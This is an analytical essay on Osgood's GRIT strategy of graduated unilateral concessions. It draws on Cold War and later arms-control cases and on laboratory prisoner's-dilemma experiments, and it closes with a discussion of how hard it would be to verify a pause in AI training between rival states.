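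Deborah Welch Larson's *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* (1987) uses Osgood's work to analyse how the treaty came about. She observed that scholars had written a great deal about how the superpowers managed crises and little about how they avoided them. After Stalin died in March 1953, the new Soviet leaders talked of peace, and Eisenhower replied that he wanted deeds, including an Austrian treaty. The talks on Austria then went nowhere for nearly two years. GRIT fits the case better than tit-for-tat, under which the two governments could have kept copying each other's refusals indefinitely. The Soviet Union broke the deadlock with a real concession and then made others. In August 1955 it announced a cut of 640,000 troops, and in September it agreed to return the Porkkala naval base to Finland.

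In return, the Soviet Union got a summit. Khrushchev badly wanted to meet Eisenhower, as the Los Angeles Times' *When the Soviets Want Yes* recalls, and Secretary of State Dulles had made an Austrian treaty a precondition. The four leaders met in Geneva in July. However, the United States did not match the Soviet troop cut, and the foreign ministers settled nothing when they met that autumn. A year later Soviet tanks went into Hungary. But Ferring, writing in 1968, called Austria the only East–West dispute between 1947 and 1959 that ended in a treaty both sides observed, and the country is still neutral.

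The step was not purely unilateral, though. *Hidden Hands and Cross-Purposes* (2012) describes the Moscow understanding as a quid pro quo between Austrian and Soviet leaders. Austria promised neutrality and paid in goods for the enterprises the Soviet Union had seized. The Western powers promised nothing, so for them the Soviet move was close to a unilateral concession.

The Soviet government also did not need to trust anyone to make this concession. Ferring emphasizes that by the end of 1954 West Germany was about to rearm inside NATO, and Soviet threats had failed to prevent it. Refusing to compromise over Austria might have hastened German rearmament, cost Moscow the goodwill it was gaining outside Europe and led the West to bring Austria into its alliance too. Bischof (1992), in *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955*, reports that other historians credit Khrushchev's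 victory in the struggle to succeed Stalin, as well as Raab's friendlier policy towards Moscow. On any of these accounts, the Soviet Union gave up a position that had lost much of its value.

Larson went on to look for cases in which such concessions could have worked but nobody made them or nobody believed them. In *Anatomy of Mistrust*, she examines five possible turning points in Soviet–American relations, beginning with the two years after Stalin's death, and argues that the two sides' goals were often compatible. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, she defines a missed opportunity as a situation in which at least one alternative was better for both sides than no agreement. The two sides can miss such an opportunity because of misperception or domestic politics, since leaders sometimes encourage distrust of a foreign enemy to justify their own rule or policies.

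Her definition is useful because it excludes failures in which one side prefers no agreement to any terms on offer. In those cases, neither trust nor patience will produce an agreement.

### The moratorium that Washington did not match

In July 1985, four months after coming to power, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and would continue the halt if the United States joined. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times, including once after the Chernobyl reactor accident in the spring of 1986. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, nearly nineteen months after it had stopped. The United States carried out more than twenty tests in the meantime.

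Gorbachev came closer than Kennedy to following Osgood's most controversial rule, which is to keep going when the rival does not respond. He also gave up more, since his weapons designers lost a year and a half of underground testing, while Kennedy in 1963 had given up only atmospheric tests that he was not conducting. But Gorbachev departed from Osgood's method by repeating one step instead of varying his steps, and by asking for a specific response, an American halt.

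The Reagan administration replied that the Soviet Union had stopped after completing a busy round of tests, and that Washington could not verify a ban well enough. It invited Soviet experts to measure the yield of a test in Nevada, but Moscow declined. More fundamentally, it said that the United States would have to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. The administration was developing new warheads and studying a nuclear-powered laser for missile defence, both of which required tests.

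If the administration meant this, it preferred both sides testing to neither side testing. Game theorists call this situation deadlock. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers mutual restraint to mutual arming. A conciliatory step cannot resolve a deadlock by making the initiator look trustworthy, because distrust is not the obstacle. By Larson's definition, the moratorium was probably not a missed opportunity while Reagan's preferences stayed as they were.

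The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing could still have worked by changing American politics, since Osgood had hoped that public pressure would push governments to respond. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to withhold money for all but the smallest nuclear tests if the Soviet Union also refrained. The House dropped the measure that autumn, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

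The moratorium had a smaller effect on verification. In July 1986 American scientists working with a private group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, whereas Khrushchev had been reluctant to allow even three foreign inspections a year. In 1988 the two governments measured each other's test explosions, and in 1990 they ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The moratorium probably helped by making Soviet openness more credible, although Gorbachev was also opening the country in other ways.

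### The troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that within two years the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000, about a tenth of the total, whether or not the West did the same. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks, and remove 10,000 tanks in all from eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union.

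This matched what the other side wanted better than the moratorium had. Western governments had worried for decades that Soviet tanks could overrun West Germany, and a withdrawal of tanks directly addressed that fear. They could also watch the withdrawal, since satellites could count tanks and Western reporters saw some of the first units leave Hungary in April 1989.

The United States took months to respond, partly because George H. W. Bush, who became president in January, first reviewed American policy. In May 1989 he proposed equal ceilings on American and Soviet troops stationed in Europe. The Soviet Union would have had to withdraw about 325,000 soldiers and the United States about 30,000. This was not generous compared with the steps that preceded it. But talks on conventional forces had opened in Vienna that March, and in November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that limited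 each of them to 20,000 tanks in Europe. Russia suspended its participation in 2007.

Gorbachev also told the General Assembly that every nation had a right to choose its own system, and by the end of 1989 the communist governments of eastern Europe were falling. The troop cuts did not cause their fall, but made Soviet tanks less likely to stop it. Two years later the Soviet Union itself broke up. Osgood's rule about retaliatory forces is meant to prevent an attack by the rival, and the Soviet Union was not attacked. His argument that the risk comes in small packages also concerns what the rival might do, not what an initiator's own allies and citizens might do. Xi Jinping has treated the Soviet collapse as a warning to his party, so Beijing is unlikely to regard Gorbachev's restraint as a model.

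### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for battlefields. It would also remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, destroying some and storing the rest. He said he would do this however the Soviets responded, and invited Gorbachev to "go down this road with us".

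Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Bush added further steps on 28 January 1992, and the next day Boris Yeltsin confirmed Gorbachev's pledges for Russia and extended some of them. He promised to eliminate a third of the sea-based tactical weapons and half of the air-launched ones. Koch (2018) writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, the largest numerical cut the country had made in so short a time. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, put the combined reduction in tactical weapons at 25,000 or more and say that no treaty has achieved cuts as deep.

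This exchange follows Osgood's pattern more closely than any other. Bush announced the step in public, committed himself to it without conditions, and asked for an answer without insisting on its terms. Bidgood counts it as a use of GRIT. But the opening step was huge, and Osgood had warned that a sudden, large concession might look like a loss of nerve. Sokov and Potter's account of American motives also does not mention Osgood. There is slightly better evidence that Osgood influenced Kennedy, since Bidgood cites catalogue entries for copies of Osgood's 1962 book in Kennedy's papers, though these do not show that Kennedy read it.

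Washington had several reasons of its own to act. The Cold War was ending, and the army no longer needed nuclear artillery in Europe. Some allies, especially Germany and South Korea, increasingly disliked having the weapons on their soil. Above all, Bush's advisers feared that Soviet weapons would fall into other hands as the country broke apart. Moscow shared this fear. Sokov and Potter report that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition coalition with an armed wing, had tried to seize nuclear weapons. Negotiating a treaty would have taken too long.

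The Joint Chiefs of Staff were willing to go further than Bush did, and first proposed eliminating all tactical nuclear weapons at sea. Civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping many of the cruise missile warheads in storage, and the government retired those only after a review in 2010. A president gives up little by destroying a weapon that the armed forces themselves want to be rid of.

Gorbachev had also proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification, but the United States was not ready to negotiate, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. Without a treaty, neither side had to declare how many weapons it had, and each promised cuts only as percentages. Sokov and Potter argue that Russia's claimed reduction of 75 per cent means little without a starting figure. It would leave 5,500 weapons if Russia started with 22,000, an unofficial estimate for 1991, but 3,750 if it started with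 15,000.

The two sides also disagreed about the meaning of "central storage", where both had promised to move some weapons. The Americans took it to mean depots far from the bases where missiles, ships and aircraft were. The Russians took it to mean any depot under the defence ministry department that guards nuclear weapons, including some at naval bases. From 1997 the two sides exchanged percentages through a NATO–Russia council, but even that stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999.

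Both countries finished late. The United States completed its cuts in 2003, five years after its first deadline. In 2004 Russia said it had nearly finished, and six months later a foreign ministry official called the initiatives a gesture of goodwill that did not bind Russia. Yet Sokov and Potter think Russia most likely fulfilled its pledges two or three years later. In 2018 the foreign ministry described the initiatives as still relevant. As far as outsiders could tell, Russia's statements about its pledges changed more than its conduct did.

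Compliance is hard to verify. In 2007 the Russian general in charge of nuclear storage said that Russia had eliminated its warheads for ground-launched weapons. In 2020 American officials concluded that it had not, because Russia was keeping short-range Iskander missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. They admitted that they relied mainly on their own intelligence, and that the two governments had not discussed the matter seriously since the mid-2000s. In 2022, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the State Department found that Russia was meeting its obligations under the initiatives. The two judgements are hard to reconcile, since Russia had kept the Iskanders throughout. The U.S. State Department (2023) referred readers to a separate report to the Senate, and the nuclear chapters of the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance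 with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) have nothing on the initiatives between New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

American presidents tried the method again without the same success. In November 2001 George W. Bush told Vladimir Putin that he would cut the American arsenal by two-thirds and suggested doing so without a formal agreement. Putin was willing to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and they compromised on a very short one in 2002. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed that both countries cut to 1,000 warheads by joint declaration, but Russia refused to discuss lower numbers without also discussing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

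### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile launched from the ground, scattering more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. China had destroyed one of its own satellites in a similar test in 2007. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests of this kind, and invited other countries to make the same commitment.

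The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008, so it already knew how, and it has the most satellites, so debris threatens it more than any other country. It kept its interceptor missiles and could still test them against targets not in orbit. The pledge was also unusually easy to check, because many countries and private companies track debris and a destroyed satellite cannot be hidden.

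More than thirty states had joined the pledge by 2024, including Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and South Korea. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on all states to make the same pledge. China and Russia voted against it, objecting that the pledge left states free to develop and possess anti-satellite weapons. They preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space. Washington had long rejected that treaty as impossible to verify.

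Only four countries have destroyed satellites with missiles: the United States, Russia (or the Soviet Union before it), China and India. Like Russia and China, India had not joined the pledge by 2024, so the states that answered the American invitation were promising not to do something they had never done. Their promises may help to make such tests unacceptable, and no country is known to have carried one out between the pledge and the end of 2024. But China had not destroyed a satellite since 2007, so two or three years without tests is not evidence of restraint. More worryingly, American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, and that year Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit.

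### What the matched steps have in common

| Step | Cost to the initiator | Could the rival check? | What came back | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union agrees to leave Austria, 1955 | Bases and influence in eastern Austria, already losing value | Yes, the troops left openly | Western troops left too, and the leaders met in Geneva; no matching troop cuts | Austria is still neutral, but the wider thaw faded within about a year |
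| Soviet Union halts nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Nearly nineteen months of weapons development | Mostly, by seismograph | No American halt, but later cooperation on measuring tests | Ended after further American tests |
| Soviet Union cuts 500,000 troops, 1988 | Much of its advantage in tanks, and some of its hold on its allies | Yes, by satellite and observers | Bush's proposal of May 1989 and a treaty in 1990 | Russia suspended the treaty in 2007 |
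| United States withdraws tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Weapons its army no longer wanted | No | Similar Soviet pledges in eight days | Most cuts held, but Russia's compliance is disputed |
| United States renounces destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Little | Yes, from debris | Pledges from more than thirty states, but not from China or Russia | Still in force at the end of 2024 |

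In the three steps that rivals matched at least in part, the initiator offered something the other side already wanted, and reciprocating served the other side's own interests. Dulles had asked for an Austrian treaty, NATO wanted fewer Soviet tanks, and Gorbachev wanted to bring scattered warheads under control. Matching the other two steps would have required the main rivals to give up something they still valued. Reagan's officials wanted tests for new warheads, and China and Russia saw a use for weapons against the satellites on which American forces depend. These interests explain the results better than the size of the steps does, since the main rivals matched neither the step that required the smallest sacrifice from its initiator nor the nuclear test moratorium, which required a much larger one.

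It also weakens the claim that these steps worked by building trust. In 1991 each president had reasons to destroy the weapons even if he expected the worst of the other. The public announcement let them act together in days, without waiting for negotiators to agree on definitions. That considerable benefit counts in Osgood's favor, but it came from coordinating two governments that already wanted the same thing. A hostile government might have made the same cuts, so by Kydd's standard they were weak evidence of good intentions.

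*Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* (Freeman, 2025) lists the conditions that scholars often credit for reassurance between the superpowers: rough strategic parity, the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, and a shared fear of China. Freeman notes that the United States and China have none of these today. But Austria regained its independence in 1955, before any of those conditions existed, so they are not necessary for every successful step. Freeman also expects the stronger party to move first, as the United States did in 1991 and 2022. But the Soviet Union moved first in 1955 and 1988, when it was arguably the weaker side and found its positions increasingly expensive to hold.

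These cases give little support to Osgood's rule of patience. Khrushchev responded to Kennedy in five days and Gorbachev to Bush in eight, while Reagan had still not matched the Soviet test halt after nearly nineteen months. Rivals who wanted to reciprocate mostly did so promptly, which favours Axelrod's advice to stop conceding when the other side does not respond. The 1988 cuts are a partial exception, because Bush took almost six months to respond, and the Soviet government would have lost his May response if it had reversed the cuts in March. If Gorbachev's long test halt helped persuade Western leaders that he was serious about the troop cuts, patience also had a benefit that does not show up in a count of matched steps.

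How easy a step was to verify did not determine whether a rival reciprocated. The 1991 exchange was the hardest of the five to verify and got the fastest reply, while the 2022 pledge was among the easiest and the governments that mattered most did not match it. Verification mattered later, for knowing whether a promise had been kept. More than thirty years on, the United States cannot determine whether Russia kept its promise about ground-launched warheads, but there is no doubt that the Soviet army left Austria.

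This evidence comes from a handful of cases that scholars and officials did not pick at random. Larson's article on Austria cites Osgood, Axelrod and Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist who tested GRIT in the laboratory, so she approached 1955 with the theory already in mind. Bidgood studied Kennedy and the elder Bush in order to recommend GRIT to their successors. If governments took fifty conciliatory steps during the Cold War and rivals answered five, a scholar who studied only those five would conclude that the strategy always worked. Offers that rivals ignored leave fewer memoirs and no treaties, and historians have less reason to write about them.

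Osgood's loose definition of reciprocation makes the bias worse, because someone who expects a response can usually find one among a large government's many actions in the following months. The Geneva summit counts as reciprocation only if a meeting is equivalent to a troop withdrawal. A fairer way to count would be to list every unilateral concession by either superpower over a fixed period and have people who did not know the theory judge what followed.

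## What laboratory experiments found

Psychologists can avoid much of that bias, because they choose who receives a concession and record every response, including refusals. From the 1960s to the 1990s, several teams tested Osgood's rules with games, nearly always a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players believed they faced another person, but their opponent was usually a script written beforehand. Researchers could therefore give some players an opponent who only matched their moves and others an opponent who announced concessions, then compare how often each group cooperated.

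### How pairs fared on their own

The Michigan arms-race game, in which players turn missiles into factories, came before most of the scripted experiments. Pilisuk and colleagues paired 128 male students, seated them in booths where they could not see or hear their partners, and had each pair play 55 rounds. A unit of payoff was worth a fifth of a cent, so two players who disarmed completely in every round would each have earned $2.20.

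By the last five rounds, most pairs had settled into a pattern. In 26 pairs, which the researchers called Doves, both players were turning nearly all their missiles into factories. In 17 pairs, called Hawks, both players were keeping nearly all their missiles. The other 21 pairs, called Mugwumps, fell in between. The researchers then looked at how the pairs had played the first five rounds.

| How the pair ended | Number of pairs | Missiles each player gave up per round at the start | Pairs in which only one player gave up more than half | Pairs with a wide gap between the two players |
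|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doves | 26 | 8.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Hawks | 17 | 4.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Mugwumps | 21 | 4.2 | 2 | 3 |

At the start, one player alone went more than halfway in 10 of the 26 Dove pairs, which ended well, but in only 4 of the other 38. One student recalled that he first thought his partner "stupid letting me win like that", and only later understood that the partner was inviting him to do the same.

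The next five rounds gave Osgood's proposal less support. By then the imbalance between players in the Dove pairs had mostly disappeared, often after each had taken a turn at being the generous one. Among the Mugwumps, generous moves became more frequent but tended to come from the same player every time. Some Hawks had also made generous moves at the beginning, got nothing in return and mostly stopped. Pilisuk and colleagues concluded that one player has to go first, since two players rarely make a generous move in the same round by chance, but that this leads to lasting cooperation only if the other player reciprocates quickly.

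That conclusion rests on a correlation. The researchers did not assign generous players to particular pairs, so the pairs that became Doves may have contained more willing people. They looked for such a difference and found little. Of five personality measures, only tolerance for ambiguity was connected with the outcome, and only when both partners scored high. Internationalist opinions made no difference, even among players whose tokens carried pictures of missiles. One active campaigner for disarmament repeatedly rearmed at his partner's expense and later explained that the chance of a large gain had been too tempting.

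The experiment also gave some support to gradual steps, though for a reason Osgood did not emphasize. In 15 of the 55 rounds, players reached their decision in twenty stages and could turn over no more than two tokens at each stage. Pairs that started with these slow rounds became Doves more often than pairs that started with quick ones. The association was moderate, about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 when converted from the published test statistic. But players did not learn what their partner had done until the last stage, so an exchange of small concessions cannot explain the effect. Pilisuk and colleagues guessed that the slow pace gave people time to reconsider. They also acknowledged that players who started fully armed may have disarmed because it was the only action available to them over the twenty stages.

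### Announced steps against plain matching

Pilisuk and Skolnick's *Inducing Trust* (1968), which they described as a test of Osgood's proposal, had people play the arms-race game against a scripted opponent. One script matched the player's last move, and a conciliatory one was slightly more cooperative than that move. Players cooperated more with either script than pairs of real players did with each other, but the conciliatory script did little better than matching.

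Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, got more encouraging results in a long series of experiments. His games usually ran for thirty rounds. The scripted opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds, followed the strategy he wanted to test in the next ten, and always cooperated in the last ten.

*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) tested four scripted strategies against 32 individuals and 32 groups. The GRIT strategy stated its general intentions, announced particular moves, and retaliated to some extent when exploited. The second strategy used announcements to deceive, the third played tit-for-tat in silence, and the fourth cooperated half the time. GRIT drew the most cooperation from both individuals and groups. The result for groups is useful because committees and cabinets make most decisions about arms, and earlier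 research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals.

GRIT's lead disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds. By then all four scripts were cooperating in every round without announcing anything, so players who had met a deceiver or a silent matcher had caught up. This is weak evidence against GRIT, which had already stopped. It does suggest that GRIT's benefit was speed, and that steady cooperation might have produced the same result a little later. Faster cooperation can still matter a good deal to two governments in a crisis.

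A later experiment makes steady cooperation look less reliable. In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors. Each player faced ten rounds against an opponent who cooperated half the time, then ten rounds of GRIT, tit-for-tat or unbroken cooperation. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT. Even the cooperators may have taken silent, unbroken cooperation as weakness, or not known what to make of it.

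The results for competitors are the more interesting ones, since Osgood's critics worry mostly about rivals who want to win. The competitors rated people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did, which is roughly how each superpower saw the other, but GRIT still worked on them. Every player in a prisoner's dilemma also has the payoffs that Kydd gives a hostile state, so in that respect cooperation was harder in the game than it would be between two frightened but friendly governments. In another respect it was easier, because the players had many rounds ahead.

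Governments that take a unilateral step usually give the rival time to examine it before responding, which makes the step easy to exploit. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) tested GRIT under this condition with 96 people, who chose before the opponent, after it or at the same moment. When the opponent cooperated half the time, players who chose second cooperated less than the rest. When it followed GRIT, all three groups cooperated more than the matching groups facing the other opponent, including the players who could have exploited a concession they had already seen. The difference lasted through the final ten rounds, when the opponent no longer retaliated. But the experiment compared GRIT only with an opponent that cooperated half the time, which is an easier comparison than tit-for-tat.

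### Which of Osgood's rules do the work

Each GRIT script combined several of Osgood's rules, so its success does not show which rules helped. The comparison with tit-for-tat is particularly hard to interpret because Lindskold and Collins's version of tit-for-tat included no messages, and GRIT might have done better because it included them.

Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, tested the effects of strategy and communication separately. Forty men and forty women played a game with six levels of cooperation, described to them as an arms race. They faced either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without messages. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat overall, and GRIT with messages did best. Tit-for-tat with messages did less well, so messages alone cannot account for GRIT's success. Betz concluded that GRIT needs explicit communication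 to work at its best. Osgood's rule about announcing each step therefore has good support, and it is also among the easiest for a government to follow.

The announcements have to be true. In the 1978 comparison, the script that announced moves to deceive the other player drew less cooperation than GRIT, although both sent messages. The effect of a player's announcements therefore depended on what the player did next.

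Osgood also wanted the initiator's step not to depend on the rival's response. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, tested that rule with handwritten notes. After ten rounds, some of their 48 players received a note that said in effect "If you cooperate, I will". Others received one that said "I will cooperate; it's what we have to do to get our most points", and a third group received no note. Both notes increased cooperation. The unconditional one increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent cooperated every time and was easiest to exploit.

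Kennedy's conditional pledge of June 1963 was closer to the weaker, conditional note. But the unconditional note also gave a reason and spoke of "our" points, which may have persuaded players that the writer understood the game and meant well. Adding the same reason to the conditional note would show whether the lack of a condition or the explanation made the difference.

Retaliation is harder to assess, because Osgood's own rules mention it only as a response to an attack, while most of the GRIT scripts included some. *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1967) reported experiments that varied it directly. Morton Deutsch, a social psychologist at Columbia University's Teachers College, compared an opponent who returned good for evil, which he called Turn the Other Cheek, with a Nonpunitive one who protected itself without hitting back and a Deterrent one who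 threatened and counterattacked. He also tried a "Reformed Sinner", who began aggressively and then changed. His team thought the first results were suspiciously close to what it expected, so it repeated the experiment with almost no contact between researchers and players. The results were very similar, except that turning the other cheek after a hostile start drew less cooperation than it had the first time.

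The exception matters for GRIT because a state that changes course in an arms race is a reformed sinner to its rival. Pure forgiveness from such a player seems fragile. In another experiment, players at first cooperated more with an opponent's promises if that opponent had earlier answered their fines with equal ones. The difference soon faded, probably because the opponent never punished anyone who took advantage of the promises. Together, the experiments favour a conciliator who can retaliate and occasionally does.

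Deutsch's group had also begun to study whether a conciliator's strength matters, and in 1980 Lindskold and Aronoff published a test of this using GRIT. They gave the conciliator more power than the player, less, or the same amount, and reported that GRIT drew cooperation at all three levels. This fits the historical cases, in which both weaker and stronger states have gone first, although a weak state can lose its capital and a weak player in a game faces no such risk.

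Osgood expected a long hostile history to be the main obstacle to a first step. Lindskold, Betz and Walters (1986), in *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates*, tried to create such a history in the laboratory. In two studies with 200 players in all, a scripted opponent first made the conflict worse. It ignored the player's moves for a long time, never cooperated, punished competition faster than it rewarded cooperation, or used threats to force cooperation and then exploited it. In the second study it sent threats, insults or challenges. Cooperation rose after each kind of provocation once the opponent began a programme of announced conciliation.

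In a further stage of the second study, the opponent went back to competing without announcing it, and the players became highly competitive again. Earlier promises and good conduct did not prevent this. Similarly, the Soviet resumption of nuclear tests in 1961 ended nearly three years of matched restraint. Osgood asked initiators to persist through setbacks but said less about how easily a single lapse of their own could undo their progress.

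Lindskold reviewed the evidence in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978 and judged that laboratory research supported most of Osgood's points. He was the most active experimenter on the proposal, and he or his former collaborators ran most of the later studies. Betz, who ran the 1991 comparison, had worked with him on the study of hostile climates. Supporting results from an independent team would make the case stronger.

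### What it costs to be generous

Although GRIT succeeded, Betz found that players exploited the GRIT opponent more often than the tit-for-tat opponent. Messages reduced the deception but did not remove the problem, and Betz suggested modifying the strategy. A follow-up with 120 players, using the same kind of game, tested the obvious modification of adding tit-for-tat, so that the conciliator matches the other side's moves between its own initiatives. The modified strategy had no advantage over standard GRIT in that study.

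A conciliator can accept more exploitation when the other side is more likely to respond. Suppose two players of the Michigan game are stuck in mutual armament, each earning nothing, with twenty rounds left. If one disarms completely, it loses 20 units in each round without an answer and earns 20 in each round of mutual disarmament. If it is willing to wait k rounds for an answer before giving up, it will gain on average when the chance of an answer is greater than k/(20 − k). Waiting one round is worthwhile if that chance is above about 5 per cent. Waiting three rounds requires about 18 per cent, and five requires 33 per cent. A player who waits ten rounds cannot gain, because the ten remaining rounds can at most recover the loss.

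Small opening steps change these figures considerably. If the player gives up only a quarter of its missiles while it waits, and both sides disarm fully after an answer, waiting ten rounds is worthwhile once the chance of an answer exceeds 25 per cent. This arithmetic underlies Osgood's advice to be patient with small steps. The calculation assumes, however, that a small step is as likely to draw an answer as a large one. Kydd's followers deny this, and none of the experiments on GRIT tested it directly.

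Other researchers have studied strategies that raise the stakes without any announcement. *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* describes one called "raise the stakes", in which a player contributes more after a round of mutual cooperation and drops to the partner's level whenever the partner has contributed less. Like Osgood's initiator, the player increases cooperation step by step, but does not keep making concessions while waiting for the partner to reciprocate. The paper reports that this strategy and tit-for-tat often lead to high cooperation when two people play.

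Generosity has a clearer advantage when players sometimes misread each other. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar tested this in 2002 with a game in which partners gave each other coins and chance occasionally altered a gift. Strict tit-for-tat did poorly because each accidentally small gift led to a deliberately small one in return. A partner who returned one coin more than it had received drew more cooperation under the same conditions. Axelrod had recommended a similar softening of tit-for-tat, and the extra coin applies Osgood's idea on a very small scale.

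Patchen's *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (1987) reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of real governments. He concluded that the laboratory and international evidence both showed that a policy of general reciprocity usually gains an adversary's cooperation if the initiator also makes unilateral gestures to break out of mutual competition. This policy combines Axelrod's reciprocity with Osgood's opening gestures, but omits the long series of unreciprocated steps on which they disagreed. It fits the experimental results better than either strategy in its pure form.

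### From students to governments

Assuming an even split, the 1978 and 1981 experiments each had 16 players per strategy. Samples that small can reliably detect only a very large effect, in which the average player in one condition cooperates more than about 84 per cent of players in the other. Smaller differences would often go undetected, and those that did reach significance would tend to look larger than they are. The experiments are therefore better evidence that announced conciliation helps than of how much it helps.

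Most players were American students, who won at most a few dollars an hour. A separate part of Deutsch's report gives a little information about both problems. An international group of psychologists ran the same bargaining experiment at five American sites and in Louvain, Paris and Utrecht. Results differed as much among the American sites as between countries, which suggests that nationality by itself was not the main source of variation. People also bargained more cooperatively for money than for points. This is slight evidence against the idea that real stakes make people ruthless, but nobody knows whether the trend continues when national survival is at stake. When the researchers gave the two sides unequal power, people bluffed somewhat more.

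A scripted opponent is also a better conciliator than any government. It carries out every announcement on time, with no leaks, lost elections or badly timed spy flights to interfere. The other player sees each move at once and knows its value, whereas Washington and Moscow lacked that clarity about the nuclear withdrawals of 1991. A player who misjudges the opponent loses points and keeps playing, but a state may not be able to recover from misjudging a rival.

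All of the games are also designed so that both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, whereas governments dispute whether this is true of their own situation. Because none of Lindskold's players stood to gain from mutual defection, his experiments could not show what announced steps do in a deadlock like the one over Gorbachev's test moratorium.

The experiments also leave out allies, legislators and companies. Lindskold and Collins's groups came closest to including them, but each group faced a single opponent and had no constituents to satisfy. *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* contrasts the success of reciprocal strategies between two people with games that have more players, in which cooperation commonly decays. A two-player game may be a fair model of Washington and Moscow in 1962, but West Germany's objections helped slow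 the exchange in 1963.

Survey experiments study public attitudes, which the games leave out. In one, people played the defence minister of one of two imaginary nations that were developing weapons and making war more likely. They tended to think threats would work better on the other country than on their own, and that conciliation would work better on their own. Osgood's psycho-logic predicts this belief, which is an obstacle at the start of GRIT because a government that thinks its rival responds only to force will not make the first announcement.

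Voters also interpret a rival's concessions through what they already believe. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, in *The Price of Peace* (2020), ran two survey experiments with Americans on the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's concessions changed opinions of Iran most among people who had least needed reassurance, so these costly signals polarized opinion. Yoder and Haynes's players had behaved more as Kydd's theory predicts, but they had no past dealings with their partners. Lindskold's insulted players had something closer to a history with their partners, but it went back only half an hour, whereas Iran and the United States had been enemies since 1979.

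## Whether AI restraint can be divided into visible steps

Players in the laboratory games made concessions with tokens or moves of known value, and the other player soon saw what they had done. Governments that wanted to try GRIT on AI would have to work out what to concede. Most of the obvious options are either hard for a rival to see or too small a sacrifice to prove much.

### What a usable step has to be

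Osgood's rules impose two requirements. The rival must be able to see whether the initiator has done what it announced. The steps must also be small enough, individually and in total, that the initiator can withstand the rival not reciprocating.

Third, a step must give the rival something it already wants, as the steps that rivals matched in the historical cases did. Last, according to Osgood's critics, the side taking a step must give up enough for the rival to believe the step is sincere.

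These requirements conflict. A step that gives up little is safe, but it is weak evidence of the initiator's intentions, and the concession a rival wants most may be the most dangerous one for the initiator to make. AI adds another conflict, because the surest way to let a rival verify restraint is to admit its inspectors, who may learn how to build better models.

### An atmospheric test and a paused training run

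An atmospheric nuclear test sends debris across borders, so each superpower could check the 1963 ban with its own instruments. If those instruments found no debris, the other side was very probably keeping its word.

A training run sends no comparable signal across a border. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some things outsiders can examine, such as satellite images, power infrastructure and records of chip sales. These can help a rival find a data centre and estimate its size, but they reveal much less about what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run finished ones for customers (inference). A company that suspended its largest run would probably use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, so from above its data centre would look about as busy as one that had secretly kept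 training.

Underground tests are the better nuclear comparison. The 1963 treaty left them out because they were hard to tell from small earthquakes, and training runs are similarly hard to tell from the ordinary work of serving customers.

Finished models do not reveal a short pause either. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single index and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A 30-day hold would therefore leave the best score a little over one point below where it would otherwise have been, while Epoch's uncertainty range for a single leading model is typically three to five points wide. Companies also release models at irregular intervals, so a one-month delay would not stand out.

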